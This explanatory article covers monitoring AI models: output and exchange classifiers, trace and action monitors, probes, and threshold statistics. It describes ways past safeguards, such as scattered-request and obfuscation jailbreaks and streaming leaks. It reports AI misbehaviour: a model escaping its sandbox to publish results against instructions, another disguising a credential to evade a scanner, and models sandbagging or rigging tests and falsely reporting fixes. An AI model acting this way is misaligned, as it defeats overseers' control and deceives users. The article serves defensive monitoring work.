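# Filtering an AI system's final outputs and monitoring its intermediate computation: what each catches, costs and misses

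## What a monitor can read and how it is scored

No training method yet guarantees that a large language model will behave well, so companies that build these models use monitors to check for harm while people interact with the models. A monitor is any automatic system that scores a model's behaviour for harm and can trigger a response. Some monitors are small classifiers, and others are full language models instructed to read another model's work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that companies, outside organisations and governments already use language models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

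A monitor can read a model's final output, its intermediate computation, or both. The final output is the text or file that the model delivers to its user. The intermediate computation is everything the model produces on the way there, including its written reasoning, its use of tools and the numbers inside the network. Developers have to decide where to check because they have limited compute for checking, and users and reviewers will tolerate only so many false alarms.

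The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* treats this as depending on both the monitor and the model. A smarter monitor raises it, and an agent whose reasoning is hard to follow lowers it. A detection rate therefore describes one monitor reading one model, and may not hold if either changes.

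### One request through an agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly software build keeps failing and fix it. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. The agent starts with a prompt, which contains the programmer's request, the developer's standing instructions, and any files or earlier conversation.

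The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Whoever runs the model can copy these numbers as they are computed. The model also computes activations for each token it writes, so they remain available throughout the response.

The model next writes a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem in text. For example, it might consider a missing library and decide to rerun one test. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. The call has no effect until the software around the model executes it, so a check can run before then.

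A tool result, such as a test log, a file or a web page, comes from outside the model. An attacker may have planted instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. The model reads the result, reasons again and calls another tool, perhaps hundreds of times, before it delivers a final output such as "the build works again, and here is what was wrong". The session is the complete record of this process.

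| Monitor | What it reads | Earliest moment it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt | Before the model starts |
| Output classifier | The final output alone | When answer text exists |
| Exchange classifier | The final output with the request behind it | When answer text exists |
| Trace monitor | The reasoning trace, often with the tool calls | Before the action that the reasoning leads to |
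| Action monitor | Tool calls and their results | After the model proposes a call, before the call runs |
| Probe | Activations | During the computation of any token |

Real systems combine several kinds of checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers who build agents, describes automatic checks on the input, tool calls and final output, as well as pauses for a person to approve sensitive actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly use language models to review an agent's actions, its reasoning, or both.

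What a monitor finds depends on the evidence it sees. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that saw only an agent's actions with monitors that also saw its reasoning. The reasoning helped when an agent disclosed a hidden side task there but left no sign of it in its tool calls. The paper still kept actions alone as its main setting, because a reasoning trace may be missing or may not reflect what drives the behaviour. An overseer can also create new evidence after the fact. *Monitoring Monitorability* improved detection by asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them.

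### Misuse and misbehaviour

Misuse is harm that a user seeks and the model assists, as when someone asks for help making a weapon. Misbehaviour is harm that the model causes against the wishes of its user or developer. It includes cases where an agent obeys instructions that an outsider planted on a web page.

When someone misuses a chatbot, the final output is a natural place to look, because the harm comes from dangerous instructions reaching the person who wants them, and a monitor can read the text before it is delivered. When the model itself misbehaves, the final output is often harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which staff told a model to post its results on a training benchmark only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an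 hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the open internet, and submitted the results publicly. The results were a real improvement in how to train a small language model, so they contained nothing for a harmful-text filter to catch. The misbehaviour was in how the model published them, which is visible in its tool calls.

In another case from the same period, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote in both its reasoning trace and its comments to the user that it was working around the scanner, so a monitor reading either could have caught it.

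That openness is convenient, but nobody can count on it. In misuse, the monitor is up against a user who controls the prompt, whereas a misbehaving model produces the evidence against itself and could write reasoning that looks as innocent as its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends monitoring reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

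The kind of harm only roughly predicts where a monitor will find it. A user who directs an agent to break into a computer network commits misuse through tool calls. A model that falsely reports its tests as passed misbehaves in its final output, although a reader can't tell the report is false without checking the tool results. Developers who serve the public have to guard against both misuse and misalignment, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists protection against both under external deployment.

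### Before the action or after it

A synchronous monitor finishes its check before an answer reaches the user or a tool call runs. An asynchronous monitor reads the record afterwards, or follows the work with a delay. *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, ties the choice between them to the purpose of the monitoring. A slow monitor is enough for learning about bad behaviour and preventing the next instance, but whether it can stop the current one depends on how quickly the damage happens.

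Redwood Research splits that speed into the grace period between the start of an attack and the first harm, and the rate at which damage then accumulates. If an agent hides a weakness in some code, a reviewer who finds it the next morning does as well as one who blocks it immediately, provided nobody has exploited it yet. A stolen key to a paid service costs money every hour, but the owner can stop the loss at any time by disabling the key. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, may be quick, and nobody can undo it. Redwood Research calls harms that are both rapid and hard to recover from "live failures", and these call for a synchronous check. The group is unsure how much risk live failures pose, and so how much priority synchronous checks deserve.

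Synchronous checks make the agent wait while the monitor works. They also require more monitor calls, because the monitor has to judge each action separately, whereas an asynchronous monitor can read a long stretch of the session at once. Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, the documentation for a commercial product that monitors coding agents, describes using both. The product pauses the agent for a check lasting seconds when a single action could do irreversible harm, such as a destructive command or the exposure of secrets. A later review, which can never interrupt the agent, looks for patterns that emerge over many turns, such as ignored instructions or premature claims to have finished.

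That division leaves a gap. After the incidents with its persistent model, OpenAI concluded that steps can look acceptable individually but add up to something no one would have approved. It therefore built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of steps and can pause the session for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

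Much monitoring is slower than instant but faster than next-day review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a scheme in which classifiers on activations run at every token the model writes and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is fast enough for a slow leak, but a live failure could be over by then, which is a good reason to cut such runs off from the internet as well, as OpenAI has begun to do for its higher-risk work.

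When a monitor flags something, the system can respond in several ways, each with drawbacks. It can block the action by withholding the answer or refusing to run the tool call. It can suspend the agent until a person has reviewed the case, though Redwood Research expects this to become prohibitively expensive as agents take on more work, unless people have to approve only a tiny fraction of actions. It can take the next action from a weaker model that the developer trusts more, at some loss of quality. It can ask the same model to try again, which helps little if the model was trying to cause harm, since it may attack again. Milder responses are to escalate the case to a more expensive monitor or to alert a person while the work continues. Products combine these responses. In Apollo Research's system, after the automatic reviewer has refused two calls in a row, the system asks the human developer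 instead of refusing again, because an agent that keeps being refused is stuck in a loop that more refusals will not break.

### Thresholds and error rates

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold at which the score triggers a response. Apollo Research's reviewer rates each tool call from 1 to 10 and compares the rating with two thresholds, one for asking a person and a second for outright refusal. Lowering a threshold catches more harm and disturbs more innocent work. Three rates describe the result:

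- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

Recall is measured only on harmful cases, and the false positive rate only on harmless ones. Precision is measured on both, so it also depends on how common harm is, and in most deployments harm is rare. If a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 90 of the harmful exchanges. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

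In symbols, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of harmful cases,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the example, *f* is one in a thousand and *p* is one in ten thousand, so false alarms far outnumber catches. Raising recall would barely improve precision, since even a monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of only 9%. Lowering the false positive rate would improve it much more.

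| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

For the same reason, a monitor's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision in deployment. If half the test cases were harmful, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 99.9%.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If every flag blocks an answer, one harmless exchange in a thousand gets no answer, which many services could accept. If a person spends five minutes judging each flag, reviewing the flags from the million exchanges takes about 90 hours. If flags go to a slower and better monitor, an arrangement called a cascade, that monitor reads about 1,090 exchanges instead of a million.

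### Comparing monitors

Suppose one monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and another has 70% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. These figures don't show which is better. Lowering the second monitor's threshold would raise both its recall and its false positive rate, and at 5% false positives its recall might be above or below 90%. A fair comparison sets both monitors to the same false positive rate and compares their recall.

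The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Setting a monitor's thresholds at the same percentile of honest scores may not produce matching false positive rates. *A False Average* (2026) set the threshold for each of three AI agents at the 95th percentile of the monitor's scores on that agent's honest work, which should give about 5% false positives. The actual rates were 8%, 26% and 8%, because the honest scores bunched between 0 and 0.1 and many runs tied exactly at the threshold. Comparing recall across the agents at these thresholds would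 overstate how well the monitor did on the second agent, where it flagged far more honest runs.

AUROC scores a monitor without fixing a threshold, but an operator has to choose one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the tool results an agent reads. A probe used the agent's activations from just after the agent had read the planted text to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions. It ranked the attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. Gao labels this evidence insufficient because there were fewer than 40 such cases, but two other benchmarks showed a milder form of the same pattern. On those, monitors that combined activations with visible text reached AUROCs of 0.96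 and 0.94 and caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting.

A monitor behaves this way if, for example, it scores 8% of harmless cases above every harmful one and the other 92% below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that keeps the false positive rate to 5% is above every harmful case's score, so recall is zero. Only the far left end of the ROC curve matters at the false positive rates in the table above, and AUROC is a poor measure of performance there.

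Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold's false alarm rate is no more than 5%. The chance that 59 cases would all miss the top 5% of scores is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5%. By the same formula, a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases. The cases must be separate tasks, not steps of one task, because false alarms add up over a long session. One of Gao's four test settings supplied only 23 independent cases, so the procedure set no threshold. The calculation holds only if live traffic resembles the calibration data. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to produce a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20%.

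## Classifiers that read the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built an output classifier. The researchers wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something it was trained to refuse. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that get past safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. A person without expertise who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of little use.

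Their system had an input classifier, which read the prompt, and an output classifier, which read the answer without the prompt. The team made both by fine-tuning (further training) language models on examples generated from a written policy.

### From a written policy to a score

The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, lists in ordinary language what content to restrict and what to permit. The chemical weapons version restricts help with acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. It permits school chemistry, cooking, information about medicines and much else. It also permits harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because the team wanted this classifier to flag only chemical weapons.

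Training examples based on the permitted list improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that can distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a lower threshold for flagging text without exceeding its limit on false positives.

The team generated training data from the policy using a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse. This model wrote requests in all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removed accidental refusals. The team then created variants of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles, so that the classifier would be trained on the same content in many forms. It also added ordinary requests and answers collected from contractors. Because the data comes from the policy, a developer who discovers a new threat can edit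 the policy and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose the version of Haiku trained only to predict text, because versions with chat training made worse classifiers. They suspect that chat training teaches a model an idea of harm that differs from the policy's. For instance, the model may learn to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

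The output classifier has an extra layer that produces a probability of harm after every token. It computes this from its own activations as it reads, and it sees nothing of the guarded model except the text. For an answer with label *y* (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless) and a probability *p*ₜ after each token *t*, training minimizes

Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ) + *λL*.

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. *L* is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly, which the team kept, with weight *λ*, to stop the model from drifting too far from what it had learned before. The formula compares every *p*ₜ with the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict, from the first words on, whether the answer will be harmful.

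In use, a single high score permanently stops the answer, so only the highest score so far matters. Training on that running maximum gave better results but was unstable, because each update depended on a single token. The team began by training on the separate scores and shifted gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier that wrote its verdict as text was more accurate than one with the extra layer. The team still chose the extra layer for outputs because it simplified scoring during streaming.

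This first deployable system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic. Error rates varied widely with the type of question. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

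Almost all of the extra compute came from the input classifier. In the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled, prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. The output classifier was the same size as the input classifier but processed only about 3% of the tokens.

### Cutting an answer off midway

Chat products show text as the model writes it. A classifier that waits for the full answer either lets the user read harmful text first or makes every user wait. A streaming classifier avoids both problems, but it can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless or stop a harmful one too late.

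Sharma and colleagues measured how often their system stopped too late. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, cut each flagged answer at the token where its score crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge what the user would already have seen. The model judged this text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17%. During public testing, a bug in the surrounding software also let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the cause.

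In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out that their downloadable streaming classifier unavoidably leaks some text, because whatever the model writes between the start of the harm and the cut-off has already reached the user. Where the policy can tolerate no leak, they advise holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it. The classifier stops an answer when one token scores at least 0.975, or when two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold lets it catch harmful answers only a word or two long, and the lower one is meant for answers that drift into harm gradually.

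Classifiers can often tell early whether an answer will be harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested five classifiers trained on full answers. Given only the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer performance. Training classifiers to judge partial answers can help further. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced a monitor trained on 29,000 exchanges with labels on individual tokens. Mishra and colleagues report that it needs on average only about 18% of an answer to classify it accurately. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trained a classifier to predict how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer would be. This classifier stopped more harmful answers in time than a comparable one trained to find the point where harm begins.

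These results may overstate how well the method works, because many harmful answers in training and test sets are harmful from the start. In the main training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 98% of the unsafe answers were unsafe from their first token. An attacker who knows about the monitor can ask for an answer that begins harmlessly, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no defence against this yet.

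According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Handle streaming refusals*, an answer that is cut off ends with a code meaning "refusal" and usually the category of policy involved, such as cyber harm. A refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. After a cut-off, the application has to remove or rephrase the flagged turn, or clear the conversation, because continuing without doing so produces more refusals. It can also send the request to a different model.

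### The case for filtering outputs

Three claims support checking the answer. Dangerous information has to appear in the answer before anyone can use it. The filter needs only the text, not access to the model's internals. And it works regardless of how the model produced the answer, whether a user tricked the model or it helped without being tricked.

There is good evidence that answers carry information that prompts lack. Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models and labelled the nearly 42,000 answers. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, yet at least 93% of the answers to those prompts were safe. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. Filtering on the prompt alone would therefore block many prompts that would have received a harmless answer.

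The gap is partly due to definitions, since in two of the four datasets "malicious" means prompt injection, not a request for something harmful. The researchers' five classifiers still did much better with the answer than without it. They were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing here would score about 0.04. Scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.51 with the prompt alone and from 0.65 to 0.89 with the answer included. The comparison somewhat favours including the answer, because all the classifiers were trained on prompts and answers together, and one trained only on prompts might do better on prompts alone.

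Reading answers also helps against disguised requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifier did better on jailbreak styles left out of training than on those included. They suggest two reasons. A new disguise changes the prompt but not necessarily the answer, so the output classifier's input may be no different. Many of the new disguises also made the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

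Of the three claims, the one about access holds up best. A company can put a text classifier in front of any model it serves, including one it did not build. But the classifier must be capable enough to interpret the text, and the 26% false positive rate on graduate-level chemistry suggests that a small one may not be. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. A classifier that stays small while the guarded model improves will probably make more mistakes on expert material.

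A classifier that reads only the final answer benefits from ignoring the model's thinking when the answer itself is dangerous, because instructions for making a nerve agent are just as useful whatever the model meant by them. But the classifier can miss harm that depends on facts the answer leaves out, as when a coding agent falsely reports that its tests passed. Showing users the reasoning trace creates a different problem, because the trace may discuss a harmful request at length before the model declines it. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 only on final answers and say that covering traces would require separate training data.

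The claim that harm has to appear in the answer is the weakest, and it fails in at least three situations.

In the first, the harm is an action, such as a break-in that an agent carries out through tool calls, and the final output may show no sign of it. HaloGuard 2.0 excludes tool calls unless they appear as text in the answer. Anthropic designed the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, to cover both advice about hacking and hacking by agents, including steps such as reconnaissance and moving from one machine to another. A text classifier can also read tool calls, but it is then working as an action monitor.

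In the second, a user combines many answers into something harmful. Some testers of the 2025 system split a harmful task into parts that looked innocent. A detailed policy offers some protection, since a part may still be specific enough to break a rule. If no part breaks a rule, a classifier that scores one answer at a time has nothing to flag. Catching this requires a record of the user's earlier requests. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to defend against attacks that span many requests.

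In the third, the answer is in code, so the harmful content reaches the user in a form that the classifier can't interpret.

### Two weaknesses of the 2025 design

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's earlier design further and found two classes of attack that got past it.

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless context. The model puts the pieces together and responds, but nothing in the text looks like a harmful request to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. Some disguises, such as standard text encodings, are readable without the prompt, and an output classifier can learn to recognize them. Others produce fluent, innocent-looking text whose harmful meaning is clear only to a reader who has seen the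 request.

The 2025 team had foreseen part of this. It trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, because the output classifier would not be able to read coded text. Each classifier read only part of the conversation, so each depended on the other. If a request for a code got past the input classifier in scattered pieces, the output classifier received text it could not understand.

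These attacks make the model less accurate, because a model that has to decode a request and disguise its answer has less capacity left for the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, and it normally answered 74% correctly. Under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise, its accuracy fell to 32% and 49%. The researchers were worried by the gap between those figures, since it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy even less. Both attacks used disguises that are readable without the prompt, so the figures don't show how much accuracy a model loses when it writes in a code that depends on the request.

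### The exchange classifier

Anthropic responded by replacing both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It scores the prompt by itself before the model starts to write. As the model writes, the classifier scores the new tokens in batches, using the whole conversation as context. It stores the results of processing the prompt so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch.

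Reading the request along with the answer helps a classifier catch coded answers, because the request usually contains the key to the code. If the user has told the model to use one word in place of another, a classifier that has read that instruction can translate the answer back. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, attributes the old weakness to judging prompts and answers separately, when the attack depended on the link between them.

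It also helps against scattered requests, though less directly. The pieces may still look harmless when the classifier first reads the prompt, but the model often has to put them back together in its answer, which gives the classifier another chance to catch the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that the resulting text often resembles the ciphers that their input classifiers had learned to block.

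Human testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the new design as in the older one, but its classifiers used 50% more compute. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the added context, because the exchange classifier was also built on a larger, more capable model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) than the old output classifier. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference. Anthropic has since reduced the compute needed by running an exchange classifier only on conversations that a less compute-intensive check has flagged.

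### Whether it is still an output filter

The exchange classifier is still an output filter in terms of the access it needs. It reads the text that passes between the user and the model and doesn't need activations, the reasoning trace or tool calls, so a company could use one with a model whose workings it can't see.

However, a classifier that sees both the prompt and the answer can score well in training by judging the prompt and largely ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had done this. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, but only one turned harmful partway through. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless answer, which it should have done at least a few times if it had been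 judging the answers. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

This happens because nearly every harmful answer in the training data is harmful from its first word, so training does little to teach the classifier to base its judgment on what the model goes on to write. The team generated about 106,000 new answers, pairing each harmless one with a harmful answer to the same prompt. They trained a copy of the classifier on these and averaged its weights with those of the original.

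False positives on six public benchmarks fell by 38%, and the classifier missed fewer harmful answers overall. But averaging undid some of the improvement from retraining. In an earlier round of the work, the retrained copy caught 72.6% of the answers that turned harmful partway, while the averaged model caught 47.6%. The team still released an averaged model because it scored better on the benchmarks.

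HaloGuard 2.0 is a very small model, and a larger one may learn to read answers more easily. Still, there is reason to check how far the verdict of Anthropic's exchange classifier depends on the answer, since Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier for the job without extra training for reading answers. Matched pairs like those used for HaloGuard would measure this.

Anthropic has deliberately blocked many requests without waiting to see what the model would write. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its cybersecurity classifiers check both requests and outputs, and that the company sets them to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic went further for biology and chemistry, sending most requests on those subjects to a less capable model. A biologist with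 an innocent question therefore usually got the weaker model's answer, even if Fable 5's would have been harmless. Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner, and said it hoped to narrow the restriction as soon as possible.

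## Monitors that read the reasoning trace

A trace monitor is a language model that checks the reasoning a model writes between the request and the answer for signs of harm. A classifier that reads only the request and the answer does not check this reasoning.

### What a trace monitor does

Suppose the coding agent with the broken nightly build can't find the fault. It writes in its reasoning trace that it could change the failing test so that the test always passes. It makes the change and tells the programmer that the build works again. An output classifier doesn't flag that message. An action monitor detects an edit to a test file, but programmers often edit test files for good reasons. The trace contains the reason for this edit, so a monitor that reads the trace can tell the edit from an honest repair.

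Monitors usually read more than the reasoning trace. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by a team at OpenAI, compares monitors that read only the trace, monitors that read everything except the trace (the tool calls, their results and the final answer), and monitors that read the whole session. OpenAI generally gives its own monitors the whole session. Trace-only monitoring is mostly a way to measure how informative the trace is by itself.

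The monitor's instructions name a property to look for, such as sabotage or cheating on a test, and the monitor predicts whether the session has it. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, early work mostly used less capable language models as monitors, giving them written instructions but no special training.

People outside the company that built a model may get only a summary of its reasoning trace, and a monitor that reads the summary can't find clues the summary leaves out. When METR tested monitors, for example, it had unsummarized traces from GPT-5 but only summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

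A trace may reveal more than an answer about what a model intends. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. If the reward depends only on the result, training shapes the trace only through its effect on that result and doesn't push the model to make its reasoning look good. Developers do train its answers to look helpful and harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore likens the trace to activations, because both may contain things that training discourages in answers, including an intent to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their traces when they misbehaved.

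For a developer to rely on this, four premises have to hold:

1. Hard tasks force a model to put its reasoning into text.
2. The text contains the part that matters for safety.
3. A monitor can recognise that part.
4. Training and model design leave the first three true.

### Hard tasks and written reasoning

The first premise comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in one layer can feed higher layers, for the same token and for later ones, but not lower layers. The model can return a result to the bottom of the stack only by writing it as a token and reading it back in. If a calculation has more dependent steps than fit in one pass through the stack, the model must write some of it out as text.

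Suppose a network can perform 50 dependent steps in one pass through its layers. It can solve a 30-step problem and write only the answer. For a 500-step problem, it has to write down intermediate results, much as a person needs paper to multiply large numbers but not small ones.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that a transformer must use its reasoning trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The paper calls this the externalized reasoning property. The need for working memory follows from the transformer's design, but the readability of the trace is an observation about current models, which learn from human writing and mostly use words as people do. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings.

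Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to, which the paper calls a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. This habit can let a monitor catch misbehaviour, but a model may lose the habit or suppress it. A clean trace on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

Models can now solve much harder problems without a written reasoning trace. UK AISI measures this with mathematics problems that a model must solve without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested before it had got past an estimated 6 minutes or so. In September, when the institute's estimate for Astra was about 30 minutes, it cautioned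 that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

The 40-minute figure is for mathematics and may not apply to planning a break-in. But a person can plan many harmful acts in that time, so the premise now holds for fewer kinds of harm than it did a year ago. Its proponents never claimed that every serious harm requires long reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says that harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer. It leaves the general question open because people increasingly trust AI systems with work in which one short action could do great damage.

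### Whether the text contains what matters

A long reasoning trace can still omit the information a monitor needs. An agent might write out the technical steps of a job without ever stating what the job is for. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that this could happen even on hard tasks, because the property it describes guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text.

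To find out how often it happens, researchers need to know what actually influenced the model, which they can't observe directly. *Monitoring Monitorability* infers it with three kinds of tests.

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. In one example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about cybersecurity, and in some runs the prompt also states that the model will not be deployed if it has advanced knowledge of the subject. If the scores fall in those runs, the statement caused the fall, and a monitor should find signs of its influence. In one trace, the model reasoned about deliberately picking a wrong option, while in another it got the question wrong without any such reasoning. Nobody can tell whether the second run was concealment or an honest mistake, but researchers can compare how often the monitor detects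 the influence with how far the scores fell. To keep the comparison fair, they tell the monitor in every run that the prompt included the statement, even when it didn't.

A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. If the model answers correctly, it must have used one of those methods, so the monitor looks for that method in the trace.

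An outcome-property test sets up a situation where the result shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but all its tests pass, the model must have subverted the tests. In one such trace, the model considered a trick that it called "arguably cheating". In another, it subverted the tests without mentioning anything improper and told the user it had made the fix.

The team scores a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone. With recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the score is

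*r*(1 − *f*).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 on this measure, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. One that is right on 99% of both positive and negative cases scores 0.98, however rare the behaviour is. Measures that include precision would be misleading here, because models differ in how often they misbehave.

The OpenAI team found that most leading models of 2025 were "fairly, but not perfectly" monitorable. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. Developers can often make monitoring easier, with about the same performance on the task, by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model uses more compute in total, and the team calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

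In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind scored reasoning traces for legibility and coverage, without planting any influence for a monitor to find. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the steps that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each trace from 0 to 4 points on both, and the researchers converted the scores to percentages.

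The evaluation used only difficult questions that the model had answered correctly. On easy questions, the model may already have its answer before it writes the trace. A muddled trace for a wrong answer to a hard question may show only that the model was confused. To answer a hard question correctly, the model must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere, and coverage measures how much of that reasoning appears in the text.

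| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The scores drop when traces are bad. When the researchers garbled good traces or put them into code, legibility fell to between 0 and 50%, and deleting steps lowered coverage. The few real lapses included answers from GPT-OSS that were absent from its reasoning and unsupported by it.

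These scores support the second premise under favourable conditions. The models were answering benchmark questions and had no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests against models that try to evade a monitor. The scores also come from models from 2025, which could do much less without writing out their reasoning than Astra can.

### Whether a monitor can recognise it

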